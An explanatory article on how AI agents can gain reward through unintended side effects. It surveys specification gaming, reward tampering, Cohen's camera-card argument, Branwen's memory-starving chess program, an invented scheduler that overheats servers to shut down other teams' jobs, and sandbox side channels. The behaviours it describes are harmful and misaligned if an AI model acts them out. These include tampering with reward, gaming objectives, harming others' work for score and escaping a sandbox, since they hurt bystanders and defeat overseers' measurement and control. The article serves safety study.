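# How AI agents can gain reward through unintended side effects

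## What it means for an agent to exploit a side effect

An AI *agent* is a program or machine that acts on its surroundings step by step in pursuit of a goal. The designer usually expresses the goal as a number, the *reward*, and trains or programs the agent to maximize it. A *side effect* is a change that the agent's actions cause but that is not part of the task as the designer conceived it. For example, a cleaning robot wears down the carpet, and a program that assigns work to computers warms the room they are in.

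Most side effects don't change an agent's reward. An *exploited side effect* is one that itself raises the reward, so training encourages the agent to cause it, whether or not people would want the result.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists harmful side effects and rewards that an agent can game as separate causes of machine learning accidents. It attributes both to the designer specifying the wrong objective, so that even a perfect learner with unlimited data would behave badly. Exploited side effects belong partly to each problem, which is one reason the terminology for them is inconsistent.

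### Agents, actions and rewards

This subject usually arises in *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards its behaviour brings. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot earns positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) sets out the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process. The *state*, s, is the condition of the environment at a given moment. The *action set* is everything the agent can output or do at a given step, as its designer describes it. A transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function, R(s), assigns a number to each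 state. The agent's *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task, such as a game or a working day. "Expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. In chess, the states are board positions and the actions are piece moves. The reward comes only at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

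The designer specifies an agent's action set and reward function, but when the agent acts in the physical world, nobody specifies the transition function, which describes what follows from each action. Those outcomes depend on physics, other people's software and other people. The designer knows at best some of them, and side effects are among the ones the designer doesn't know about.

A short action set gives less protection than one might expect, because it limits an agent's outputs but not the effects of those outputs. A chess program outputs only moves, yet the machine running it draws current and gives off heat. Engineers use the term *side channel* for a physical route, such as heat, timing or radio emission, by which a computation affects or is affected by its surroundings outside its official inputs and outputs.

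### The reward stands in for what the designer wants

A designer who wants a robot to keep an office clean has to give it a measurable goal that stands in for cleanliness, called a *proxy objective*. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* recommends thinking of reward functions in general as proxies for the true objective, not definitions of it, because it is impractical to build a reward that perfectly captures a complex real-world task.

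Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot cleans more on days when it uses more bleach, and so rewards bleach use as a proxy for cleaning. The robot can then raise its score by pouring bleach down the drain. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar robot whose explicit objective is to minimise visible clutter, and which may end up hiding things under tables.

*Specification gaming*, which many authors call reward hacking, is the general name for scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which put the bottom face on top. As Krakovna and colleagues point out,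 the learning algorithm found a good solution to the problem it was given, so the fault was in how the researchers had specified the problem.

In the Lego story, the designers were scoring the position of the red block, so there was no side effect that mattered. The cases below differ because something outside the task changes.

### Harm that the reward ignores

Amodei and colleagues describe a robot whose job is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or scrape the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance.

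An objective about one aspect of the environment implicitly sets the value of every other aspect to zero. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that the robot loses a hundredth of a point each second and that going round the vase takes one second longer than knocking it over. The robot then scores a hundredth of a point more by knocking the vase over, because it loses no points for breaking it.

The robot gains reward by taking the short route, and breaking the vase adds nothing. If the vase were unbreakable but toppled just as easily, the robot would take the same path and get the same score. A useful test for whether an agent is exploiting a side effect or only ignoring harm is whether its reward falls when the effect is prevented and everything else stays the same.

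Everitt and Hutter formalize this idea with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. An agent has an incentive to influence a feature of the world only if the reward is downstream of that feature, and it can act on the incentive only if the feature is downstream of one of its actions. The shattered vase is downstream of the robot's movement, but the reward is not downstream of the vase, so the robot has no incentive to break or protect it.

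The boundary is less clear than it looks in the example. If the vase is in a narrow doorway, knocking it aside clears the agent's path, so moving the vase now raises the reward, though spilling water on the floor still doesn't.

### A side effect that pays: an invented example

In this hypothetical example, an agent schedules one team's jobs on servers that several teams share. At each step, it can either start a waiting job on a free server or leave the job in the queue. It earns points for the work that team's jobs complete, normally 10 an hour, or 80 in an eight-hour day.

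The agent can instead begin the day by running its most power-intensive jobs at the same time, on neighbouring servers in one rack. The rack overheats, the servers slow down to prevent damage, and the agent earns nothing in the first hour. Then, with probability 0.5, the room's safety system reduces the load by shutting down the other teams' jobs. The agent's jobs spread onto the freed machines and earn 20 points an hour for the remaining seven hours. If the safety system leaves the other jobs running, the agent goes back to earning 10 points an hour.

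| Course of the day | First hour | Each later hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scheduling | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Overheating, rival jobs shut down | 0 | 20 | 140 |
| Overheating, rival jobs keep running | 0 | 10 | 70 |

The expected total from overheating is 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 70 = 105, compared with 80 for ordinary scheduling. Overheating is better on average, even though half of the overheated days end with a lower total than an ordinary day. If the probability of a shutdown is p, the expected total is 70 + 70p, which exceeds 80 whenever p is greater than 1/7. Overheating can therefore be worth trying even if it fails to cause a shutdown on nearly six days in seven.

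Whether overheating earns more also depends on the episode's length. Overheating earns nothing in the first hour and 15 points on average in each later hour, so over n hours it yields 15(n − 1), compared with 10n without overheating. These totals are equal at three hours, so an agent has a reason to overheat if its reward covers the whole day, but not if it covers only the next two hours.

The agent has no action called "overheat". The rack overheats because of the combined heat from the jobs running on it. Suppose its cooling can remove 6 kilowatts and each heavy job produces 0.8. Seven jobs produce 5.6 kilowatts, so the rack stays cool, but an eighth raises the total to 6.4 and the temperature climbs. Starting the eighth job is the same kind of permitted action as starting the first, and it would have had no significant effect if the neighbouring servers had been idle. A designer who checked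 each action separately would therefore find nothing to forbid. In the formal model, the overheating comes from the transition function, which the designer did not write.

The agent doesn't need a thermometer either, or anything resembling a concept of heat. On some days during training it will happen to bunch its heavy jobs together. Those days average 105 points, and a learning algorithm that shifts the policy toward whatever preceded high totals will shift it toward bunching. This does require that the agent try the pattern often enough for the average to show, which is a real restriction when the pattern is rare or elaborate. (The example also takes for granted that a job schedule can overheat a rack, which is a question about hardware.)

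A designer who discovers this can penalize the agent each time the rack overheats. The expected gain from overheating is 25 points, so any penalty above 25 removes it. With a penalty of 30, overheating brings an expected 75 points, less than ordinary scheduling. But the right penalty depends on quantities the designer may not know. If the true chance of a shutdown were 0.8, the expected gain would be 46 points, and the agent would still gain 16 after a penalty of 30. If the chance were as originally assumed but the temperature sensor caught only half of the incidents, the penalty would have to exceed 50.

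The fine covers only heat. The agent might also crowd out the other teams by filling a shared disk, or by starting so many jobs at once that a circuit breaker trips. Each route would consist of permitted actions, and the fine on heat would not reduce the reward from either. The designer with the vase faces the same impossible list, but the box-moving robot breaks an unlisted object only if the object happens to be in the way, whereas the scheduler's reward favours any unlisted route that gets rid of the competition. An *impact penalty* is of interest because it would not depend on naming each route. It subtracts from reward in proportion to how much the agent changes its environment relative to some *baseline* state or course of events.

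### When the agent changes the score itself

Throughout the invented example, the agent's jobs really do complete more work, and the scoring system counts that work correctly. In *reward tampering*, by contrast, the agent changes the process that computes or delivers the reward instead of doing the task. In the server room, the agent would do this by editing the log that the system uses to count completed work.

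An agent can tamper with its reward because the reward has to exist somewhere physically. Amodei and colleagues note that even something as abstract as a board game score depends on a sensor or a set of transistors, which an agent with a wide enough range of action could alter. Everitt and Hutter distinguish an agent's ordinary behaviour, which changes reality to match the objective, from tampering, which changes the objective to match reality. Their running example is a small grid world in which the reward equals the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. The agent's task is to push diamonds into the area, and it would be tampering if it rewrote the formula so that rocks increased its reward.

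An agent can tamper with the reward function, with the human feedback that trains it, or with the information that reaches it, as when a robot glues a picture in front of its own camera. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews work by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than one in a hundred cases, and the training curriculum was artificial, so the result shows that the behaviour can arise but gives little indication of how often it would.

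An agent can exploit a side effect and tamper with its reward in the same act. If the heat in the server room made the counter of completed jobs run fast, the agent would raise its reward through a side effect that also corrupts the measurement. Krakovna and colleagues describe a more ambiguous case, a traffic-routing system that could satisfy its users by giving good directions or by nudging them toward destinations that are easier to reach. They see no clear line in this case between meeting the users' preferences and manipulating them.

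### Where specification gaming overlaps

Some of these cases count as specification gaming, but which ones depends on the definition. Krakovna and colleagues define it as satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. On a narrow reading, the robot that breaks the vase has not gamed its specification, because it still delivers the box. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which an action is specification gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. Knocking over a vase to save a second could meet that definition.

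The overheating scheduler is gaming its specification if the designer wanted the shared machines to be used well. If the designer cared only about getting one team's work done, then 105 points is a real improvement on 80, and the word "gaming" doesn't fit well. The other teams lose their computing jobs in both cases. Experiments can show whether an agent exploits a side effect, because that depends on what raises the reward, but whether the result counts as gaming also depends on what the designer intended.

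Reward tampering usually counts as gaming, though terms vary. Krakovna and colleagues treat avoiding it as one of the challenges in overcoming specification gaming. Everitt and Hutter use "reward hacking" as the umbrella term and divide it into tampering and "reward gaming", which exploits a flawed objective without altering it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for the general failure and "reward hacking" for cases that exploit the reward signal or the evaluator, such as the tests that check a program. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some authors restrict "reward hacking" to what happens during training. Dharna and colleagues instead distinguish gaming the training signal from breaking constraints that the developers intended but never enforced. The scheduler belongs mainly in the second category, though they describe the two as somewhat overlapping.

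These differences affect how to read the evidence, since most published counts are of specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested gamed its specification at least some of the time in a majority of their eight settings. In one setting, the model has to summarise a set of articles, but one of the files is empty and the grader checks little beyond the format of the answer. A model that invents a summary for the missing article exploits a weak check, but it does not raise its score by changing anything in its surroundings. A high rate of such behaviour is therefore at most indirect evidence that the same model would exploit a side effect like the overheated rack.

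## The informal argument and the objections to it

The overheated rack is one invented case. The general argument holds that a capable agent will tend to find and use routes of this kind wherever they exist. It rests on five premises:

1. The agent's actions have effects that the designer's description leaves out.
2. Some of those effects lead to states with a higher reward than the intended behaviour reaches.
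3. The agent can discover or infer that they do.
4. The agent selects its actions by the reward they bring.
5. Nothing charges the agent enough for the harm to cancel the gain.

The server-room arithmetic applies more generally. If trying a route reduces the reward by c and brings a penalty f, but has a probability p of adding G, then trying it raises the expected reward whenever pG > c + f. For an effect the designer never thought of, f is zero, so if c is also small, a small chance of a slight gain is enough. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, gives an extreme case in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He says that an agent that could raise its probability of lasting maximal reward from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent would choose the actions that do so.

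Everitt and Hutter support premise 3, that the agent can find the route, with a short argument about reward tampering. They argue that people can easily see how rewriting a reward function would raise the score, so there is "no principled reason" why a future system built to maximize reward could not see this too. This suggests that discovery is possible in principle, but leaves open how capable the system must be and whether it would find the route in practice. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent which has found an easy source of high reward won't be inclined to stop using it, so one chance discovery could shape its behaviour for a long time.

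### Rich domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, gives the best-known support for premise 2, that some unplanned effects increase an agent's reward. He calls a domain *rich*, relative to human intelligence, if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and if the known rules don't let people easily prove that a given event or goal is unattainable.

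Tic-tac-toe as a pure game is not rich, because it has only a few thousand positions and a patient person could check them all. Yudkowsky places it at the low end of a spectrum of richness, followed by chess and Go as pure games. Tic-tac-toe played in the real world is richer than all three, because it also involves players, a table and a room. Further along are the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole.

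His list of ways to win a real game of chess begins with moves chosen to fool this particular opponent. It also includes annoying, bribing, drugging or shooting the opponent, switching the pieces while nobody is looking, paying off the referees, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The most exotic entry is forcing badly designed circuits to act as a radio to reach a nearby wireless network.

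Some entries on the list need more than chess moves. A program that can only output moves can't hand anyone candy, so bribery requires an agent with a much wider set of actions. Fooling the opponent takes only moves, and the radio might too, because it would work through a side channel. For an agent limited to moves, premise 2 depends on entries like these last two, which are a minority of the list.

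The length of such a list can matter more than the plausibility of any one entry. If 300 unlisted routes each had a 1 per cent chance of working, independently of one another, then at least one would work with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. (The numbers are made up, and real routes often fail for shared reasons, which would lower the figure.)

Yudkowsky claims that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all that people know. He proposes that people give at least a one-third probability to a superintelligence having strategies they can't foresee, if its options are more complicated than reporting which mathematical statements have proofs. This is a rule about how cautious to be, and he has no observed frequency to base it on. Calling a domain rich is also partly a statement about human ignorance. Being unable to prove that a profitable side effect is absent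 doesn't show that one is present, but a designer who wants to rely on its absence needs an argument for it.

### What an agent with many options can probably do

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) develop a similar idea into a more careful argument about reward tampering. They consider an agent that learns its goal from signals, such as a large reward when people are satisfied. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is itself what satisfied people, and no observation can refute this.

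Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box whose screen displays a number between 0 and 1 representing how good the world is. A camera films the screen, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Two models of the reward fit everything the agent has seen so far. In the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box, while in the *proximal* model, it equals the number that reaches the camera.

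The agent can test its models of reward by holding a card in front of the camera. The distal model predicts that reward equals the number on the box. If the box shows 0.6 and the card reads 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 0.9, which refutes that model. From then on, the highest-scoring plans are those that secure control of the camera's input.

The argument that an agent would take control of its reward signal rests on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where reward comes from, and it must plan sensibly about which uncertainties are worth resolving. It must not dismiss the proximal model at the outset. Experiments must require little sacrifice. The agent must also be able to take control of the signal, and the assumption is that an agent with a rich enough action set can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical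 argument rules out.

This assumption is premise 2 with the burden of proof placed on anyone who denies it. Cohen defends this by arguing that "there is no way to do this" is a claim about an enormous space of plans. He allows exceptions, such as an agent sealed in a room with its human operator, in an episode that ends as soon as anyone opens the door. Using figures that he deliberately tilted toward optimism, he put a 15 per cent probability on the assumption failing for at least a tenth of very advanced agents.

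An interviewer for Hear This Idea suggested holding up some false cards during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal model would still fit the training data with a small amendment. If a button marks the readings to ignore, then under the amended model, reward equals whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. But he thought it was worth studying whether many such amendments could make the proximal model so complicated that an agent would never consider it.

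### A chess program that frees up memory

Cohen's agent has to reason about cameras, but Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist on AI, has described step by step how a program could exploit a side effect without reasoning about its surroundings. Branwen was replying in a forum discussion where one participant had pointed out that chess and Go programs became superhuman without anybody seeing them kill other programs to get more computing resources. Another had answered that a chess search "would never hit upon killing other processes".

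The program works like AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind built to play chess, Go and shogi. It searches a tree of possible continuations, and a neural network guides the search by estimating how promising each position is. Memory limits the size of the tree, because the number of positions multiplies with every move the program looks ahead. Programmers normally cap the memory a search can use. Suppose they forget the cap or define it badly, for instance by limiting the depth of the tree instead of the number of positions.

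The tree then grows until the computer runs out of memory. The operating system shuts down a program to free some, but not necessarily the one that used too much. Branwen had seen Linux do this. If the search survives and other programs don't, it can use the memory they were using. The tree can then grow wider or deeper, which makes the evaluations more accurate, and the program wins more games.

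More complex positions tend to lie deeper in the tree, so a position's complexity indirectly indicates how much memory the search has used. If play improves after the other programs stop running, training reinforces the behavior that came before. The program learns to widen its search aggressively early in the game, until memory runs out, and to use the extra memory for the rest of the game. It can learn this without representing the other programs or the operating system.

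Branwen notes that in AlphaZero itself, the benefit might look like random noise in the network's estimates, so the argument works better for variants in which the network directly controls how the tree grows. There are other reasons to expect a faint signal. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a search that examined every continuation would gain only about a fifth of a move in depth from twice the memory (log 2 ÷ log 35 ≈ 0.2). AlphaZero's search is selective and would gain more from the extra memory. But AlphaZero trains by playing itself, and if both sides run on the same machine, the freed memory helps both and much of the advantage cancels out.

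The account therefore shows that a route could exist. It is modelled partly on a real case in which evolved tic-tac-toe players crashed their rivals by making them run out of memory. A participant in the discussion objected that a simple cap on memory would prevent the whole sequence, and that a programmer who thinks about memory management doesn't need a theory of goal-directed agents to add one. That is correct for this route, but the programmer still has to think of memory, and the argument from rich domains is about routes that nobody thinks of.

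### Why AlphaGo doesn't threaten its opponents

If side effects that increase reward are so common, one might expect the strongest game-playing programs to have found some. In *AI Safety, Anthropomorphizing, and Action Spaces*, David Spies asks why DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo never arranges its stones to spell out a death threat and frighten its opponent into resigning.

Spies argues that AlphaGo doesn't spell out threats on the board because its model of the game contains no human psychology. In that model, an opponent has no life or sanity to protect, and a threat is just a series of bad moves. He rejects the explanation that AlphaGo lacks the necessary actions, since spelling a threat takes only legal moves. He also argues that neither more computing power nor training on a larger board, with room for longer messages, would make AlphaGo do it.

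Spies applies the same reasoning to a more worrying system, a superintelligent stock market adviser that can send requests to Wikipedia. Some sequence of requests might exploit a security flaw and let the system out onto the wider internet. He guesses that the system's model of web requests would contain no such flaws, even if real ones existed and its permitted requests could reach them. He thinks a system would try to affect the physical world only if it had an incentive to do so from the start.

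One respondent replies that AlphaGo's training data gave it almost nothing from which to build a model of people, because it learned from games against itself and from the games of strong players. If it had trained the same way against a very accurate simulation of a person, the respondent would expect it to learn intimidation reasonably well, especially if the simulated person never adapted. Another respondent suggests adding a cheat to the game, so that a player who spells "I WIN" in stones wins at once, and testing which training methods lead an agent to discover it. This respondent suspects that AlphaGo's search method is well suited to finding good Go moves but not to finding messages.

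Spies and his respondents mostly agree that AlphaGo is an exception. It trained by playing copies of itself, which never resign out of fear, so threats never earned it any reward. Cohen makes the same exception for chess. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than one involving a planet, a computer and a simulated game, so an agent that had only ever seen chess would not consider the longer one.

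The disagreement is about how far AlphaGo resembles other agents. A scheduler that learns on the same servers it heats up gets rewards that depend on what the heat does, so its data do contain the effect. Without a model that includes the route, an agent can't plan to use it, but it can still find the route by chance and have training reinforce the result, as in Branwen's story. Spies's objection is therefore strongest for agents that learn in a closed simulation, and it weakens as training moves into the setting where the agent will work.

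### Effects that leak out and knowledge that leaks in

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist who writes as davidad, turns part of Spies's intuition into an engineering proposal in *Side-channels* (2022). He grants that nobody can fully stop a computation from affecting its surroundings, because everything that happens in a computer radiates information. An observer with an accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic sensor can pick some of it up. But he argues that careful engineers can prevent a computation from learning about the world outside it.

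The argument treats the computation as a pure mathematical function. If a deterministic function runs correctly, its result depends only on its inputs. The same inputs would give the same result on a different machine, in a hotter room or on another planet, so the result can't carry any information about the machine or its surroundings beyond what the inputs contain. A system inside the computation can learn what the inputs reveal, and perhaps something about how much computing power is available.

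Dalrymple sets two conditions. First, the training inputs must be equally likely in an alternate universe with different physics, where octopus-like minds built the AI. Second, the sandbox, the sealed environment in which the program runs, must have no clock, network access or source of randomness, and its memory must correct its own errors. Go self-play satisfies the first condition, but large collections of web text don't. He suggests a simulator of randomly shaped objects obeying Newton's laws would be more useful than Go self-play and somewhat riskier. Dalrymple does not think either condition holds by default.

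Respondents looked for ways in which physics could still get in:

- **Hardware faults.** Cosmic rays, heat and electrical disturbances sometimes flip bits in memory, and a program can notice. Dalrymple cites a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, which implies at most 0.06 expected faults. A run of 100 million device-hours would have between 0.02 and 2. He adds that the few bits an attacker might gain this way would be close to random, with nothing useful in them about life on Earth.
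- **Timing.** Spectre, a family of processor flaws, lets a program infer data that it has no permission to read by measuring how long operations take. Dalrymple answers that such attacks depend on a clock or some other non-deterministic feature, which his sandbox removes. One respondent was unconvinced, because a program might improvise a clock. Writing to memory rapidly enough can flip neighbouring bits, and the number of writes this takes might reveal how long an instruction inserted between them had lasted.
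- **Rounding errors.** If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, tiny rounding errors in the total give away how the machine divided the work. A system might use clues like this to guess the type of processor and then look for a known weakness. Dalrymple thinks much of computer arithmetic is what any civilization would arrive at, so the clues are poor. He would filter out the details that vary between manufacturers.

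The dispute over timing is the hardest to settle because it concerns flaws that nobody has found yet. Dalrymple points to blockchain programs, which must be fully deterministic so that every computer in the network reaches the same answer. Training a large model is harder to make deterministic because thousands of processors work at once and their results can arrive in varying order. He argues that a laboratory could still enforce determinism with no noticeable loss of speed. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* builds on his argument and concludes that keeping an AI system inside a sandbox is more feasible than many people in the field had assumed.

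Dalrymple was concerned that a system might learn virology or psychology that its makers had withheld. His conditions address exploited side effects more directly, because a physical effect can raise an agent's reward only if the reward depends on the physical state of something. Branwen's chess program benefits because the quality of its search depends on how much memory is free, which varies with what else is running. If the computation were strictly deterministic and had fixed memory, exhausting the machine's resources could not change the score.

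This protection is available only for some kinds of work. An agent that schedules real jobs, trades in real markets or answers real people has to take inputs from the world it affects. Dalrymple accepts that even a sealed system's output, if it reaches people, can have cascading effects that are hard to avoid or even notice.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes premise 4 of the argument. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. He denies that reinforcement learning generally produces such agents.

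His reason is that when a reward arrives during training, the learning algorithm works out which of the agent's computations led to it and makes similar ones more likely in future. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations the robot is running at those moments, which are about trash, cans and arm movements. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward, but it still has no motive to press the button, because training never strengthened any computation about doing so. If the robot cares about putting trash away, it even has a motive not to press the button, since that would train it to care about something else.

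A natural reply is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that seek it. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Selection is also ambiguous. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things.

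Theorems also show that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm is certain to find the policy with the highest reward. Turner objects that these conditions don't hold in the real world. An algorithm that met them would make its agent cross the globe to take drugs if the drugs gave enough reward, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives, without having it plan ahead using a model of the world. The limitation matters because a planner that predicts the reward of each option and takes the highest is designed to choose by reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which asks for proofs or experiments on the question, reports that Branwen considers reward to be the target for a broad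 range of algorithms. Branwen regards model-free learning as a fallback when nothing smarter is available, and counts AlphaZero among the exceptions to Turner's claim.

In a different reply, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the first few rounds of each game to work out what produces reward and the remaining rounds to collect it. Cohen argues that an agent that is good at this is deliberately pursuing reward, and that once it had learned to do so in games, it would probably find the strategy useful elsewhere. One answer is that a player can try hard to win a new game without wanting points that come from cheating. Such a player would behave like a reward maximizer until it had a chance to cheat, so high scores in ordinary games aren't evidence of which kind of player an agent is.

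Turner has since given up part of his case. In 2022 he argued that an agent would develop other goals before it had any concept of reward. He now points out that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they could already have computations about reward for that training to strengthen. He thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it on its own.

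How much this weakens the argument about side effects depends on what premise 4 means. It could mean that *training* favours whatever actions have brought reward. Turner agrees with that, and the argument then holds for any side effect the agent has already caused during training, such as the scheduler's overheated rack. In his own example, he says that if the robot hit the button by accident early on, training would make it more likely to hit it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the consequences, but a designer can't take that precaution against a side effect that nobody has thought of.

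Premise 4 could also mean that the *trained agent* seeks reward by any method, including ones it has never tried. Cohen's agent with the card must do this, as must any agent that works out from an engineering manual that overheating a rack would bring it reward. Turner's objection applies to these cases. If he is right, capable agents will mostly exploit side effects they came across in training, and a side effect too rare or elaborate to occur by chance during training is much less of a danger.

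### Does rationality make an agent pursue goals?

Some writers have tried to support premise 4 from the theory of rational choice, without relying on training. Their *coherence arguments* show that an agent that breaks certain rules of consistency ends up worse off by its own standards. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap their apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, leaving them with the same fruit they started with and three pennies less. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose choices satisfy a few such rules acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome.

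Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even a sufficiently rational machine need not pursue a goal relentlessly, and so need not take whatever unplanned route serves one. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes the reason. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other, so any behaviour is consistent with coherence. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that assigns 1 to its actual sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else.

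Shah has also made the point by imagining a deterministic world that an AI can predict perfectly. With no uncertainty, the theorem amounts to little more than the claim that an agent which picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. It would be odd if a catastrophe followed from that alone.

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that considerations of coherence still push agents toward pursuing goals. For example, if an agent pursues outcomes only part of the time, those goals could give it reason to remove the rest of its behavior. Another reply is that although an agent could in theory love going round in circles for its own sake, most training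 grades an agent on later results and would eliminate a preference for wasting pennies.

The reply about training is a good one, but it gives up on deriving premise 4 from rationality. Such an argument must first establish that an agent cares about outcomes, and people's decisions about how to train the agent can establish this, while coherence can't. Shah accepts that developers are likely to build goal-directed systems and that a system that really maximized reward would raise the familiar problems. Designers train the agents discussed here on a score, so premise 4 can do without the supporting argument that Shah's objection removes. Turner's question about what the training produces remains open.

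### Which premise each objection attacks

Spies disputes premise 3 because an agent can't plan a route that its model leaves out. Dalrymple's conditions also challenge premise 3, by limiting what a computation can learn about its surroundings. In a sealed system, they defeat premise 2 for physical effects as well, because heat and memory shortages can no longer alter the score. Turner accepts premise 4 as a description of how training works, but not of what a trained agent seeks. Shah disputes the attempt to prove premise 4 from rationality.

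None of them disputes premise 1, that actions have effects outside the designer's description, and Dalrymple takes it as his starting point. Nobody in this debate challenges premise 5 either, although designers have some control over whether it is true and can try to make it false with an impact penalty.

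## What mathematical results show about neglected effects

The informal argument that unplanned effects can raise an agent's reward relies on invented cases and long lists of strategies. Theorists have instead proved results in simplified models. These results concern what an optimizer does to things its objective omits, whether a proxy can ever be safe, and when an agent has an incentive to influence part of the world. Each result depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

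### Draining whatever the proxy omits

Suppose an agent has 10 units of electrical power to divide between computing, c, and cooling, k. The designer values the outcome at ln c + ln k, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The agent's proxy objective is ln c alone.

| Computing | Cooling | Proxy (ln c) | True value (ln c + ln k) |
|---|---|---|---|
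| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

The true value is highest at the even split. Moving from there to 9 and 1 raises the proxy by 0.59 and lowers the true value by 1.02. Moving another 0.9 units raises the proxy by less than 0.1 and lowers the true value by 2.2. The agent has no reason to stop before the cooling runs out, because every transfer raises its score a little.

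Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that people value, where more of any attribute is always better. Each attribute has a lower bound, and a shared constraint limits how much of everything is possible at once. The agent's proxy counts only some of the attributes. They prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the agent could reduce it slightly to gain more of a counted attribute and score higher, so it would not have finished optimizing.

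Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an omitted attribute to its lower bound need not be bad, since that bound may be tolerable. Their main theorem shows that the harm can be unlimited if pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, the agent ends up at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy is not guaranteed to cause such harm.

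The theorem requires a utility for every real number, but ln k is undefined at zero. The power example fits the theorem if its attributes are measured as x = ln c and y = ln k. The true value is then x + y, and the constraint is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 10. Neither x nor y can exceed ln 10, so in any state worth at least u, neither can be below u − ln 10. The acceptable states therefore occupy a bounded region, as the theorem requires. If a safety device guarantees 0.1 units of cooling, the true value falls only to −0.01, but if it guarantees 0.001 units, the true value falls to −4.61.

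The theorem assumes that all the attributes compete for the same limited resource, so it doesn't apply to a vase that is out of the robot's way. It also mainly concerns harm that the reward ignores. The agent gains by diverting power from cooling, but the resulting heat adds nothing to its score. On real hardware, heat would reduce the score by slowing the computer down. Suppose the machine can use at most four units of computing power for each unit of cooling. The proxy is then highest at 8 units of computing power and 2 of cooling, where the true value is 2.77. The agent keeps only as much cooling as its score requires, which is less than the designer would choose.

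One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to have the agent hold every omitted attribute constant. If it could, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a real gain. Impact penalties are meant to approximate this, but the agent would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

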